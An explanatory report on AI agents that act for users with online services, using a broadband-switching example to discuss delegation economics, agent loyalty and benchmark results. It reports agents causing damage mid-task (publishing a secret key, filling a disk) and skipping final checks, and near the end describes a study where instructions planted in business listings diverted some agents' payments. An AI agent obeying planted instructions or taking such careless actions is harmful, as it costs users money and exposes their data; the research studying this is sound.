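# AI agents as intermediaries between people and online services, and the risks of delegating to them

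## What it means to put an AI agent between a user and an online service

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to plan and carry out steps in other software with limited human input. People use agents to compare offers, fill in forms, book, buy and cancel. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect these systems to start with narrow jobs, such as ordering groceries, and later merge into a single "digital concierge" that handles most of what people now do online.

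Four parties matter in this arrangement. The user is the person the agent acts for and whose instructions it should follow; lawyers call this person the principal. The provider is the company that offers the agent to the user. The service is the website, app or public system the agent deals with. A platform is a company that connects users with sellers, content or other users on terms it sets, as Amazon does for shopping and Google for search. One company can hold several of these roles at once. Google, for example, offers agents and also runs the search engine that an agent may consult.

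### Replacing a broadband contract

Suppose a user asks her agent to replace her broadband contract within ten days, for at most €35 a month, at 100 Mbit/s or more, with a term of no more than 12 months. The instruction contains a goal and some limits, but no procedure, and it has gaps. For example, she hasn't specified whether a €60 connection fee counts towards the €35, or whether the two contracts may overlap if the old one has a month's notice period. The agent will have to ask her or settle such points by itself.

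The agent then works in a loop, which OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes. The developer's program sends the task to the model. The model replies with a request for one or more actions from a short list: click, double-click, scroll, type, press a key, drag, move the pointer, wait, take a screenshot. The program performs these in order in a browser and sends back a screenshot, which the model uses to choose the next actions. This repeats until the model requests no more actions. Its last message is either the answer to the user or a request that she take over.

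In this set-up, the model never interacts with the website directly. It receives pictures of the page, and an ordinary program carries out its actions and can block any of them. In a sample that OpenAI supplies with the current version of the guide, the program allows only screenshots and left clicks on one particular control.

In the broadband case, the agent first has to read. Suppose the first tariff page shows €29.99 in large type and, further down, €44.99 from the seventh month. Over a year that averages €37.49, so the offer fails, but an agent that doesn't scroll down will miss this. Next the agent has to choose whether to reject the tariff, open the details or look elsewhere. Suppose it finds a 12-month contract for 150 Mbit/s at €33. It then has to carry out a step with consequences, typing in the user's address to learn whether the company serves her building.

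OpenAI treats typing personal data into a form as already sending it, presumably because a website can record the text before anyone presses a button. The agent should therefore ask first, unless the user has approved that specific use of her data. The agent can log in to a site she asked it to visit if her original instruction allows it. It should ask her right before it submits something in her name or confirms a payment, even if she approved the action earlier. She should do the last step of a password change herself. OpenAI generally advises letting the agent get as far as it safely can and pausing when the next action creates a risk outside the browser. Here, the agent would compare the tariffs without interruption and stop at the order button. These are recommendations to developers, who may build agents with looser rules. How software can enforce an agent's limits is a separate problem.

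After the user approves and the agent clicks "order", the agent still has to check the result, since the click may end in a timeout or a rejected address. OpenAI advises developers to check the saved result before the agent reports success. In one of its examples, the model has to create a visitor badge for Mira. The developer's program then reads the finished page and raises an error unless it contains the words "Badge ready: Mira", so the check doesn't rely on the model's own account of what happened. For a broadband order, the equivalent would be a confirmation with the right price, speed, term and starting date. The agent should report back only after checking this, and a useful report would also mention if the old contract is still running.

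### Three routes into a service

The loop above works through the screen, as people do. The advantage is that the service does not have to prepare anything, because the agent can in principle see and press whatever a customer can, including countdown timers and boxes the company has ticked in advance. But an agent working from pictures has to click by coordinates, and a click can miss. OpenAI therefore offers a variant in which the agent receives the page's text and a list of labelled controls, such as a text box labelled "Name". For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, OpenAI recommends a third method, in which the model writes short programs that operate the browser. One such program can repeat an address check across a dozen tariffs.

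An agent can instead use a programming interface, a set of requests that a service accepts from other programs and answers in a fixed format. *AI Agents and the Progressive Intermediation Between Users and Online Services* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2026) describes the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from the AI company Anthropic that gives agents a common way to reach many such tools and data sources. The broadband company could use this kind of interface to send price, speed and minimum term as separate labelled values, so large type would not mislead the agent. But the agent would see only the fields the company included and could do only what the company allowed. If the interface has a command for ordering but none for cancelling, the agent has to cancel some other way.

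The remaining route is to talk to an agent that the service itself runs. Google announced a protocol for this, Agent2Agent, in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit, that June. Each agent publishes a short file describing what it can do, called an "Agent Card", which Rondina and colleagues compare to a digital business card. The two agents then exchange messages and can keep intermediate results during a long job. The user's agent could ask about things that no page lists, such as whether the company would match a rival's price or waive the connection fee. But the answer comes from the other side, and the user's agent cannot see how the company arrived at it.

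An agent may well combine these routes in a single task, for example by getting tariffs from a programming interface, placing the order on screen and disputing the notice period with the old company's agent. A company decides whether to publish a programming interface or run an agent, whereas the user's agent can work on screen through the pages the company already offers its customers.

### How delegation differs from advice, automation and browsing

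Delegation means giving an agent authority to act within stated limits, called its scope. Asking for information is not delegation, although the same product may handle both. Rondina and colleagues use "AI agent" loosely for three levels of system. A chatbot answers from what the model learned in training. An answer engine, such as the AI summaries in Google Search, also looks things up on the web. A task-executing agent can also act on other companies' services, and only this third level involves delegation.

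If the user only asks which contract is cheapest, she still visits the company's website and presses the button herself, and she may notice on the way that the advice was wrong. Rondina and colleagues consider the loss of that step one of two real novelties in AI agents. The other is that a language model generates its output, whereas older intermediaries retrieve something that already exists. Search engines rank links, social networks arrange posts, and "super apps" such as WeChat admit only certain services, but all of them leave the final selection to the user, even if the list is short. An agent that carries out the task makes that selection too, and any links it shows afterwards only document its choice.

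That is true of an agent that orders without asking. An agent that stops before placing the order is a less clear case, though it is probably closer to full delegation than it looks. A user who is shown one offer and asked to approve it can reject it, but she can't choose among several offers as she could on a results page.

Fixed automation differs from delegation because the customer makes every decision when she sets it up. A standing order, for example, tells a bank to pay a fixed sum to a particular account on a set day. The payment can fail for lack of money, but it cannot go to a different payee. The broadband user, by contrast, sets a goal and some limits, and the agent chooses how to reach it, including steps she never thought about.

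A browser also acts for a person on the web, and standards documents call it a "user agent". The term has two meanings. RFC Editor's *HTTP Semantics*, the standard for the protocol that carries web pages, uses it for any client program that initiates a request, including browsers, the robots that index the web, household appliances and light bulbs. A person doesn't have to be present when the program sends the request. An AI agent's software easily fits this definition, but the definition is broad and doesn't require the program to be loyal to the user.

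The definition in W3C's *User Agents* (2026) is narrower and much more demanding. W3C is the main standards body for the web. Its technical architecture group defines a user agent as any software that interacts with outside websites on behalf of its user, and expressly includes search engines and generative AI systems that perform automated actions. The group says this software owes the user protection, honesty and loyalty, where loyalty means putting her interests above those of the company that made it. When it acts out of her sight, it should show her which sources it relied on, what it did and what the results were. The document is not binding, and neither W3C nor its members endorse it. It also takes duties first developed for browsers and applies them to AI agents, for which loyalty is more demanding, because a browser mostly displays the page the user asked for, while the broadband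 agent decides which pages to open.

### Three questions about any intermediary

Whom a given agent works for is a separate question. Kapoor and colleagues ask three questions about any intermediary and treat the answers as matters of degree. The first is whether it represents one side or goes back and forth between both. The second is whose interests it advances: those of the people it acts for, its own, or a third party's. The third is how far it determines what the parties can do with each other.

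The question of how much an intermediary determines draws on a distinction in political philosophy between passive conduits and intermediaries that shape the relations they mediate (Lazar, 2024, *Lecture I*). The simplest conduit is the "tunnel" in the RFC Editor standard, a program that passes messages between two connections without changing them. Social networks, marketplaces and search engines are at the other end, since they monitor the interactions that pass through them and can intervene in them as they happen.

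A lawyer is a simple example of an intermediary because she should represent one client's interests, and her fee does not change that. She influences the deal through advice and drafting, but the client can read the contract, speak to the other party or hire another lawyer.

Whose interests a price-comparison site serves depends on where its money comes from. If broadband companies pay it a commission for every customer who signs up through it, the site acts as a go-between for both sides and gains from a switch whether or not the switch was good for the customer. It also shapes the choice through which tariffs it lists and which one it puts at the top, although a visitor can still go straight to a company that the site leaves out. A consumer association could run a site with the same layout but no commissions, and it would not earn money when a visitor switched.

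Kapoor and colleagues class today's digital platforms, including Google's search engine, as go-betweens that serve themselves and strongly shape what passes through them. A search engine connects people looking for something with websites that want visitors, and it earns money from advertisers who bid for a place next to the results. With close to 90% of the search market, Google strongly influences what people find. The W3C group, by contrast, treats a search engine as a user agent that owes its user loyalty. These views are compatible, because the W3C group sets out what such software ought to do and Kapoor and colleagues describe how they think it behaves now. But the gap between them is a good reason not to infer an agent's loyalty from the word "agent".

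The answers to these questions depend on the AI shopping agent. Kapoor and colleagues describe two extremes: the platform agent, which a platform or would-be platform controls and shapes to suit its commercial interests, and the agent advocate, which the user controls and which serves only her. Real products can fall anywhere between. The loop of screenshots and clicks doesn't reveal an agent's position, since it would be the same for both kinds. Even a perfectly loyal advocate would largely determine what can happen, because a user who relies on it won't know about a tariff it never mentions.

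Two agents could each return a 12-month contract for 100 Mbit/s at €34. Both would have followed the instruction, even if one had also found a €28 offer from a company that pays the agent's provider no commission and left it out. The user would see the same result from both agents unless their reports listed the offers they rejected.

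## The argument that agents can take over the complexity

Suppose for now that the agent is loyal and would have reported the €28 offer. The case for handing it the broadband contract, or any similar task, rests on five premises:

1. Online systems cost people time and lead them into poor choices.
2. An agent can carry out the steps cheaply.
3. Stating a goal is easier than doing the task.
4. The agent's errors, and the work of checking for them, cost less than the agent saves.
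5. Services will not respond to agents by adding complexity.

A user can judge most of these task by task, and they may hold for a grocery order but fail for a mortgage. The exception is how services respond, which depends on how many other people use agents.

### The debate of the 1990s

The argument is much older than language models. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, made it in *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994). At the time, users had to start every task and monitor every event themselves. Maes thought this would stop working as more untrained people used computers and had more to keep track of. Her group built agents that sorted email, scheduled meetings, filtered news and recommended entertainment. The agents learned mainly by observing what the user did. If she always filed messages from one mailing list in the same folder, the agent would in time offer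 to do it for her.

Maes treated trust as a separate problem from competence. Her email agent therefore had two thresholds, which the user could set. When the agent's confidence in a prediction was above the "do-it" threshold, it acted on its own. When its confidence was between that and a lower "tell-me" threshold, it made a suggestion and waited. Both thresholds depend only on the agent's confidence, not on how much harm a mistake would do, which is fine for filing email but not for signing contracts.

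Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, attacked the idea in *Agents of Alienation* (1995). He argued that an agent has only a crude model of what its user likes, so a user who relies on it will see a crude version of the world and adapt herself to it. He also expected advertisers to move from persuading people to manipulating their agents. That prediction has held up well, since companies now tailor web content to language models. His worry about users adapting themselves seems more serious for news and music than for broadband, where few people have tastes that an agent could oversimplify.

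Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland had a more practical objection, which he and Maes debated in *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents* (1997). He wanted software that people could understand, predict and control, so that they felt responsible for the result. His group had built a house-hunting program in which moving a slider for price or bedrooms immediately changed the houses shown on a map. A broadband version would have sliders for price, speed and contract length, and the user would need no agent. Maes replied that people have too many tasks to control each one directly, and that an agent complements a good interface. Their positions ended up fairly close, as Shneiderman accepted automation underneath an interface that the user controls.

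Language models have strengthened both sides of the argument. Maes's agents each did one narrow job and had to observe a user before they could help much. A current agent accepts an instruction in plain English and can try to use almost any website, but its behaviour is harder to predict than that of a slider or a program that files email.

### The economists' version

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, restates the argument in terms of transaction costs. These are the costs of using a market, which come from learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that these costs explain why firms exist. Much of the cost is human labour, and the chapter's central claim is that agents could do it for very little. One of the five authors, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon,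 though the chapter presents only the authors' own views.

On this account, people use an agent either to make a better decision than they would alone, or to make a similar or even slightly worse one with far less effort. Agents may also take on tasks that would otherwise never get done. If an agent switches broadband providers for someone who has overpaid for six years because switching is tedious, she gains a cheaper contract rather than saved time, since she would never have looked for one herself.

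There is reasonable evidence that people lose money as well as time in online markets. Shahidi and colleagues cite Michael Grubb's 2009 research on phone contracts, which found that many customers chose plans that did not suit their usage and that the companies profited. An opinion piece in The Business Times, *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies*, calls such income "inattention profits" and includes forgotten subscriptions, unclaimed reward points and mortgages that owners could refinance more cheaply among its sources, but doesn't estimate the total. In a Harris Poll survey for the marketing company Quad, *The Harris Poll Return of Touch research*, 73% of consumers believed that algorithmic pricing makes it hard to know whether they are getting the best deal.

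However, some of the time people spend online protects them. A page that makes the broadband user confirm the minimum term is annoying, but it is also her last chance to notice that the term is 24 months. An agent that clicks through the page saves her the annoyance, but it then has to notice the length of the term for her.

There is weaker evidence that agents do the steps cheaply. In principle, an agent can request dozens of quotes at once and watch prices for months. Meta's agent app, Muse, is free, and The Business Times cites a New York Times reviewer, Eli Tan, who found that it filled in tedious forms, obtained refunds and bought items at half their retail price. Controlled tests are a better guide than one enthusiastic review to how often agents fail. Shahidi and colleagues expressly set aside the engineering problem of reliability, so their chapter mostly assumes that agents can do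 the work. They also point out that agents could cost more for high-stakes tasks if more computing power produces better results, or that providers could offer agents free and earn money from advertising, which would raise doubts about the agents' loyalty to users.

### Is it easier to state the goal?

Shahidi and colleagues argue that an agent can fail to learn what its user wants because she may be unable to state her preferences fully, or because the agent may misread the ones she states. Both problems grow with the number of things she cares about. Someone selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, and can explain that in a sentence or two. A buyer cares about location, commute, schools, noise, layout, light and resale value, and probably can't say how much of one she would give up for another. Shahidi and colleagues expect this difference to predict where people adopt agents.

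The broadband request is more like the seller's. It leaves the question of the connection fee open, and it omits anything the user would think of only when she saw it, such as a compulsory router rental or a company her neighbour complains about. People often find out what they want by looking through the options, and delegation removes that step.

*Delegated agents in practice*, a speculative post on the forum LessWrong, gives reasons why personal agents might never catch on. One is that asking people for their preferences may take too much of their attention or produce answers open to too many interpretations. The post adds that companies might do better with one common interface that people use to meet their own different needs, which is close to Shneiderman's position.

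Shahidi and colleagues are more hopeful. They imagine a house-hunting agent that notices its user keeps choosing homes with large windows near parks, and asks whether light and green space matter to her. This is Maes's learning by observation again. It should work best for choices people make often, because an agent has very little to observe when someone changes broadband provider only every few years.

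### When delegation pays

Whether errors and checking cost less than the agent saves is partly a matter of arithmetic. Take a task that would occupy the user for 3 hours, and value her time at €20 an hour, so that doing it herself costs €60. If she delegates, instructing the agent and checking its work take 25 minutes, or €8.33, and the fee is €2. Delegation then saves her €49.67 before any errors. It pays if

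p × L < €49.67

where p is the probability of an error that she fails to catch and L is what that error costs her.

If an error costs €200, delegation pays at error rates up to about 25%. In the broadband case, €200 is roughly what she would lose if the agent forgot to cancel an old €33 contract and she paid for both for six months. If an error costs €5,000, the error rate has to stay below about 1%. These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them:

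| Case | Saving before errors | Highest error rate if an error costs €200 | Highest error rate if an error costs €5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | €49.67 | 24.8% | 1.0% |
| Her time is worth €10 an hour | €23.83 | 11.9% | 0.5% |
| Instructing and checking take 90 minutes | €28.00 | 14.0% | 0.6% |
| The new contract also saves her €5 a month for a year | €109.67 | 54.8% | 2.2% |
| The task takes only 30 minutes by hand | −€0.33 | never pays | never pays |

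For a half-hour task, even a perfect agent isn't worth the fee and the time it takes to instruct. The best tasks to delegate are therefore long, dull ones in which mistakes do little harm.

The rule assumes that the user makes no mistakes. If she would make the same €200 mistake 10% of the time, the agent can be wrong up to about 35% of the time and still be worth using. The rule also assumes that all errors cost the same. An agent with a 10% chance of a €200 error and a 0.5% chance of a €5,000 error has an expected cost of €45. More than half of that comes from the €5,000 error, which a user could complete dozens of tasks without seeing.

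Checking lowers the error rate but takes time. Another half hour of checking costs €10, so it is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of a €200 error by at least five percentage points, or of a €5,000 error by at least 0.2 points. How much a check achieves depends on what the user is checking. She can compare the order confirmation with her four limits in a couple of minutes. To find out whether the agent missed a cheaper offer, she would have to repeat the search, so delegating it would have saved her no time.

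Survey results are mixed on whether people save time after checking what AI tells them. In a Gartner survey from late 2025, reported in IT-Online's *Consumers want AI to help with shopping, not make purchase decisions* (2026), 54% of people who had used AI for a recent purchase said they had to double-check everything it told them, and 62% said its information had wasted their time. According to PPC Land, the advertising company RTB House found that AI lengthened purchase decisions for 42% of US shoppers. But in AdNews' *Australian shoppers want agentic AI* (2026), 53% of those already using AI to shop reported spending less time searching. These surveys collected people's impressions, mostly of tools that advise, and did not measure the time taken. They don't settle whether an agent that carries out the task saves time overall.

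The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act of November 2026 would let consumers decide how much to check. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), they would choose on first use whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria such as a maximum price, or none. This resembles Maes's thresholds, but is based on the stakes rather than the agent's confidence. Users would still have to choose their criteria well, since a ceiling of €35 a month lets through a 24-month contract that commits them to €840.

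### How services may respond

Shahidi and colleagues first describe how agents could make markets simpler. An agent should be hard to sway with a countdown timer or an uninformative advertisement, so companies would earn less from these tricks and have more reason to compete on price and quality.

The history of online shopping gives grounds for doubt. Price differences between shops largely persisted, although many economists expected the internet to eliminate them by making comparison so easy. Shahidi and colleagues expect some companies to respond to agents by obscuring prices in more sophisticated ways. They cite a study by Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison (2009) of shops selling computer memory through a price-comparison site. Some of these shops listed a poor product at a very low price to attract visitors, then steered them towards more expensive ones. A broadband company could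 similarly advertise €27 a month and move its charges into installation and router rental if agents tend not to check those fees.

The Business Times predicts other responses. Companies may raise prices for everyone to recover what inattentive customers used to pay, charge more when they detect an agent, or serve agents more slowly and show them fewer options. Some may block agents altogether, as Amazon has done. The article concludes that the savings may be temporary.

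Agents can also create trouble when no company is trying to exploit anyone. Applying for a job with a tailored letter used to take an evening, which limited how many applications people sent. Once software writes the letter, each applicant gains by applying for more jobs, and employers receive so many applications that they find it harder to pick the right candidate. Economists call this congestion, and the usual remedy is to charge for requests or make them take effort again. The network company Cloudflare already lets website owners charge automated visitors for access. If every customer's agent asked every broadband company for a discount each morning, the companies would probably start charging for quotes or stop answering.

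None of this is a reason for any one person to avoid agents. If services respond to agents by becoming more complicated, managing without an agent becomes harder, so each user gains more from having one. The change leaves people without agents worse off, while those with agents may end up roughly where they started.

### Public services and crypto wallets

The argument is different for public services because a tax office doesn't obviously profit from a confusing form, and it can shorten the form for everybody, including people who have no agent. Citizens also can't switch to another provider. An agent could still help someone who has given up on a benefit claim, but the goal "claim what I'm entitled to" is much easier to state than the facts about income, rent and household that the claim requires. A wrong answer may lead to a lost payment, or a debt to the state years later, so many such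 tasks belong closer to the €5,000 column than the €200 one.

Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, argues that rules for agents in public services should not simply follow from the rules for shopping, because public services are universal and often have profound consequences. In November 2026 he knew of no senior figure in the UK government who had published a position on agents using public services on behalf of citizens. He fears that without such a position, the large technology companies will set the terms. Agents could also cause congestion. If they made claiming easier, more people who were already entitled to help would claim it, which is a gain, but each case would take longer in an office with a fixed staff.

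Crypto wallets are a harsher test of this argument. A wallet is a program that holds the keys to a person's digital money and uses them to sign transactions, which generally cannot be reversed. Users have to approve requests that few of them can read. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote in *The Promise and Challenges of Crypto + AI Applications* (2024) that AI could help by explaining what a transaction would do and warning of likely scams, but that an interface made only of AI was probably too risky. He preferred to add AI to a conventional interface, partly because scammers can get hold of the same assistant and rehearse against it until their scam gets past it.

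In Buterin's arrangement, the user still decides and the AI checks her decision, the reverse of the broadband case. This saves her little time but is useful because it lowers her error rate. With €5,000 at stake, each percentage point reduction is worth €50 on average.

### How far people delegate now

In a survey cited by UK regulators, 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. The figures appear in *Consumer Interest and AI*, a report from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a body of four UK regulators. The DRCF began the project behind the report with its *Call for Input* (2026), which requested evidence in June on which AI risks consumers will accept. The law firm Lewis Silkin summarises the report in *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) and attributes the numbers to "one survey cited in the report", but does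 not give the pollster, sample or wording. The gap between comparing and ordering is plausible, but the 11% is hard to interpret without those details.

Other surveys put willingness to let AI buy between 4% and almost half, and much of the difference comes from whom the pollsters asked and what they offered. *Shoppers Are Skeptical About Letting AI Do Their Spending And Saving*, in Coupons in the News, reports YouGov figures that are among the lowest, with 4% of shoppers willing to let AI buy without asking and 5% if it asked for approval first. Approval mattered far more in The Paypers' *Zeta survey on AI holiday shopping*, where 9% would let AI buy gifts within a budget without reviewing each one and another 50% would if they approved each purchase. But Zeta, a marketing company, asked only people who already use AI to shop. The figure of almost half, reported in The Independent's *Almost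 half of UK consumers would trust AI to shop for them*, comes from a survey for Adyen, a payments company with an obvious interest in the result.

People's behavior also differs from what they say. In CXM's *Consumers Will Let AI Shop for Them, Just Don’t Touch the Card* (2026), 58% of respondents were open to ordering through an AI assistant, but only 6% had done so. Research for the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, found that 16% of people who manage their finances use AI for at least one financial task. Most of these users check its output against other sources.

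People are less willing to delegate as the stakes rise, as the decision rule would suggest. The identity company Signicat found that 19% would trust AI with a small purchase and 8% with a large one, according to IT-Online's *Consumers not ready for AI to make purchases on their behalf* (2026). Lewis Silkin notes that people worry much more about payments they can't undo than about a bad café recommendation. Even for small purchases, the figure is surprisingly low. One explanation is that an agent would save almost no work on a task like reordering detergent, which takes two minutes.

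People also seem to tolerate far fewer errors than the rule allows. In another survey that the DRCF report cites, 60% said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. An agent that errs on 5% of tasks has about an even chance of making a mistake within the first 14, so it would soon lose many of these users, even though delegation is still worthwhile at a 25% error rate in the €200 example. Quitting this early can be rational, because a user doesn't know her agent's error rate and an early mistake is one of the few pieces of evidence she gets.

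### Where the complexity goes

A common objection is that agents only move complexity and hide it. In the broadband case this is partly true. The tariffs, notice periods and fees all still exist, and the user must also choose an agent, decide what it may spend and which data it may use, and work out how to read its report. Some of this work is needed only once. If she sets up payment limits and uses them for fifty tasks, the set-up adds little time to each. For a single contract, the set-up could easily take longer than the 25 minutes in the example.

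Hiding complexity from users is a more serious problem than moving it elsewhere. A user who compares tariffs herself can see that they are confusing, and she can complain or avoid the worst company. If an agent compares them for her, she sees only one offer and its price. Regulators and companies may then receive fewer complaints about a bad form, even though it is just as bad for people who fill it in by hand. A fuller report from the agent would reduce this problem, but it would take the user time to read.

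People who delegate may also lose the ability to do the task. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described this problem in industrial control rooms, where automation leaves people to step in when something goes wrong but takes away the practice they need to do it well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of it in medicine. They studied experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI for colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, the share in which the doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the drop.

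Somebody who changes her broadband every few years has little skill to lose, and the company's sales staff already know far more about contracts than she does. Losing the ability to budget or read a loan agreement matters more, because people use those skills in many other decisions. Users who lose skill will also miss a larger share of the agent's errors, even if the agent gets no worse. For example, a user who no longer knows that a price can jump after six months won't look for it in the agent's report.

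## How well agents complete tasks, choose and bargain

An agent can fail the broadband user in three ways. It may leave the job unfinished, for example by ordering the new contract but not cancelling the old one. It may finish the job but choose a worse offer than others it could have found. Or it may choose the right company but pay more than a better negotiator would have. Researchers mostly test these abilities separately, and an agent that does well on one can do badly on another.

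### Finishing the task

Agents have become good at short jobs on a computer. OSWorld tests them on tasks in ordinary desktop programs and a browser, which take a person about two minutes each. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the tasks in a version called OSWorld-Verified. According to *cua-speedrun* (2026), several developers report scores above the human level.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, tests agents on 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. The agent works on a real desktop with copies of websites for email, banking, insurance claims and visa applications. In one task, it must claim travel expenses by reading the company's policy, collecting receipts from email and a bank account, and finding the employee's details in an old report. It must also respond to a message that arrives while it is working and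 ask the user about an inconsistency in the evidence.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best in June 2026. It fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, but its partial score was 54.8%. The two numbers differ because each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, which the researchers compare with the final state of the computer. The partial score gives credit for every checkpoint the agent meets, while full completion requires all of them. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses 82 of the 108 tasks, writes the two measures out. If task i receives a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, and there are N tasks, then

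Partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

An agent that scored 1, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25 on five tasks would have a partial score of 55% and a full completion rate of 20%, close to the actual result.

Whether partial or full completion is the better measure depends on the task. A well-organised, half-finished spreadsheet is useful to someone who can complete it. For purchases and official forms, full completion is usually the better guide. Suppose a test gave equal credit for finding a valid tariff, checking the address, ordering, confirming the price and cancelling the old contract. An agent that did everything except cancel would score 80%, and the user would be paying for two contracts.

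*Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported in August that its largest model achieved 21.2% full completion and 53.3% partial credit. The developers ran the test themselves, and the gain over Opus 4.8 is less than one task out of 108. Newer models have come out since, and some probably do better.

Longer tasks had much lower completion rates. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model the researchers plotted exceeded 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and all scored zero on anything longer. The broadband job from the earlier arithmetic takes three hours, so it would fall into this last group. It is probably easier than its length suggests, since much of the time goes into reading similar tariff pages, and the researchers avoided tasks that were long only because of repetition. But the agents were tested on copied websites, without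 the changing layouts and anti-robot barriers of the live web.

Cost is also a problem. Opus 4.8 used about $72 of computing per task in its best run, and GPT-5.5 used about $25 per task and completed 13% of tasks. In the earlier calculation, the user paid a €2 fee to save €60 of her time. If she had to pay $72, she would lose money even with an agent that never failed, so a consumer product has to use a cheaper set-up or stick to simpler tasks.

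The agents forgot limits the user had stated, missed information that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. They rarely failed because they used the mouse or keyboard poorly. Some also did damage while working. One published a project with a secret access key still in it, and another downloaded 372 MB of audio even though it had noticed that the disk had about 398 MB left.

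### How errors add up

Long tasks are hard partly because each extra step is another chance to fail. Suppose every step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and the agent never corrects a mistake. The chance that all n steps succeed is then pⁿ. Over 30 steps, roughly the number in an original OSWorld task, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step succeeds 74% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable succeeds 97% of the time. Over 200 steps, the same two agents succeed 13% and 82% of the time.

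These figures are in the right range for real agents. When Opus 4.8 could take only one action at a time, it averaged about 190 steps and completed 18.5% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. Under the simple formula, that means each step succeeds 99.1% of the time.

Recovery changes the result a great deal. If the agent makes an error at a rate e but notices and repairs a share r of its errors in time, the rate that matters is e × (1 − r). For an agent that errs on 1% of its steps:

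| Share of errors repaired | Success over 30 steps | Success over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 13% |
| Half | 86% | 37% |
| 90% | 97% | 82% |

Repairing nine in ten errors therefore helps as much as making 90% fewer. Yet recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of the agents' activity in *OSWorld 2.0*, even though the agents left most tasks unfinished or wrong. A share that low wouldn't be alarming if the agents had made few mistakes, because they would have had little to repair.

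The formula simplifies in two ways that matter for the broadband contract. First, some errors are much easier to repair than others. A click that misses its target shows up in the next screenshot and takes a few seconds to fix. If the agent reads a 24-month term as 12 months, every later step depends on that misreading, including any check that relies on the agent's own notes. Second, the agent can reread a tariff page as often as it likes before it submits the order, but afterwards it may need the company's cooperation to undo a mistake. An extra check is therefore most useful just before the agent submits the order.

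### Choosing among offers

Keeping to a user's stated limits is easier for an agent than choosing among the offers that meet them. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) told agents to stay within a budget or to buy a particular colour or brand, and the newest models they tested made almost no mistakes. An agent is therefore likely to reject a €40 tariff when the limit is €35, at least if it hasn't lost track of the limit.

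*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project based mainly at Microsoft, studied this in a simulated market where agents representing customers dealt with agents representing restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent could search, send messages, receive offers and pay. It had to ask businesses whether they could meet the customer's request and what they would charge. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

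They measured how well each customer did with the formula

U = V × F − P

where P is the price paid, V is what a fully suitable order is worth to the customer, and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. They set V at twice the average price of the items. Take a customer who wants a dish that costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. If her agent pays $10 at a suitable place, she gains $12. If the place has no live music, she loses the full $10.

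The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models. When the agents had to write their own searches and page through the results, the commercial models did better than either picking a random business with the right menu or picking the cheapest one without knowing its amenities. When the researchers gave them the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. So these agents could question businesses and reach a good decision when they were given the right candidates.

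When agents saw 100 search results instead of three, total customer welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The GPT-5 figure may overstate the loss, since the researchers ran that model with minimal reasoning. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. These results cast some doubt on the argument that agents help by looking at far more offers than a person would.

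One likely reason is that the agents barely compared offers. They accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate, 60%, when hiring contractors, and it accepted the third proposal only 13.3% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

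Taking the first proposal harms the user only if a later one is better. If the company with the €34 tariff answers in two seconds and the one with the €28 tariff takes ten, the broadband user would pay an extra €72 a year. Companies would also have more reason to speed up their replies than to lower their prices. The program around the model might prevent this by holding all offers until a deadline and then presenting them together, though Bansal and colleagues did not test that.

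In tests of manipulation, some businesses put fake awards, invented customer numbers, scare stories about rivals or instructions addressed to the agent into their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most resistant model and hardly reacted to any of it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted too, although the most forceful instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two of the small open models were far more vulnerable, and planted instructions often diverted all of their payments to the manipulative business. Resistance to manipulation evidently doesn't make an agent compare offers, since Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the two models that always took the first proposal in some conditions.

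### Position, labels and wording

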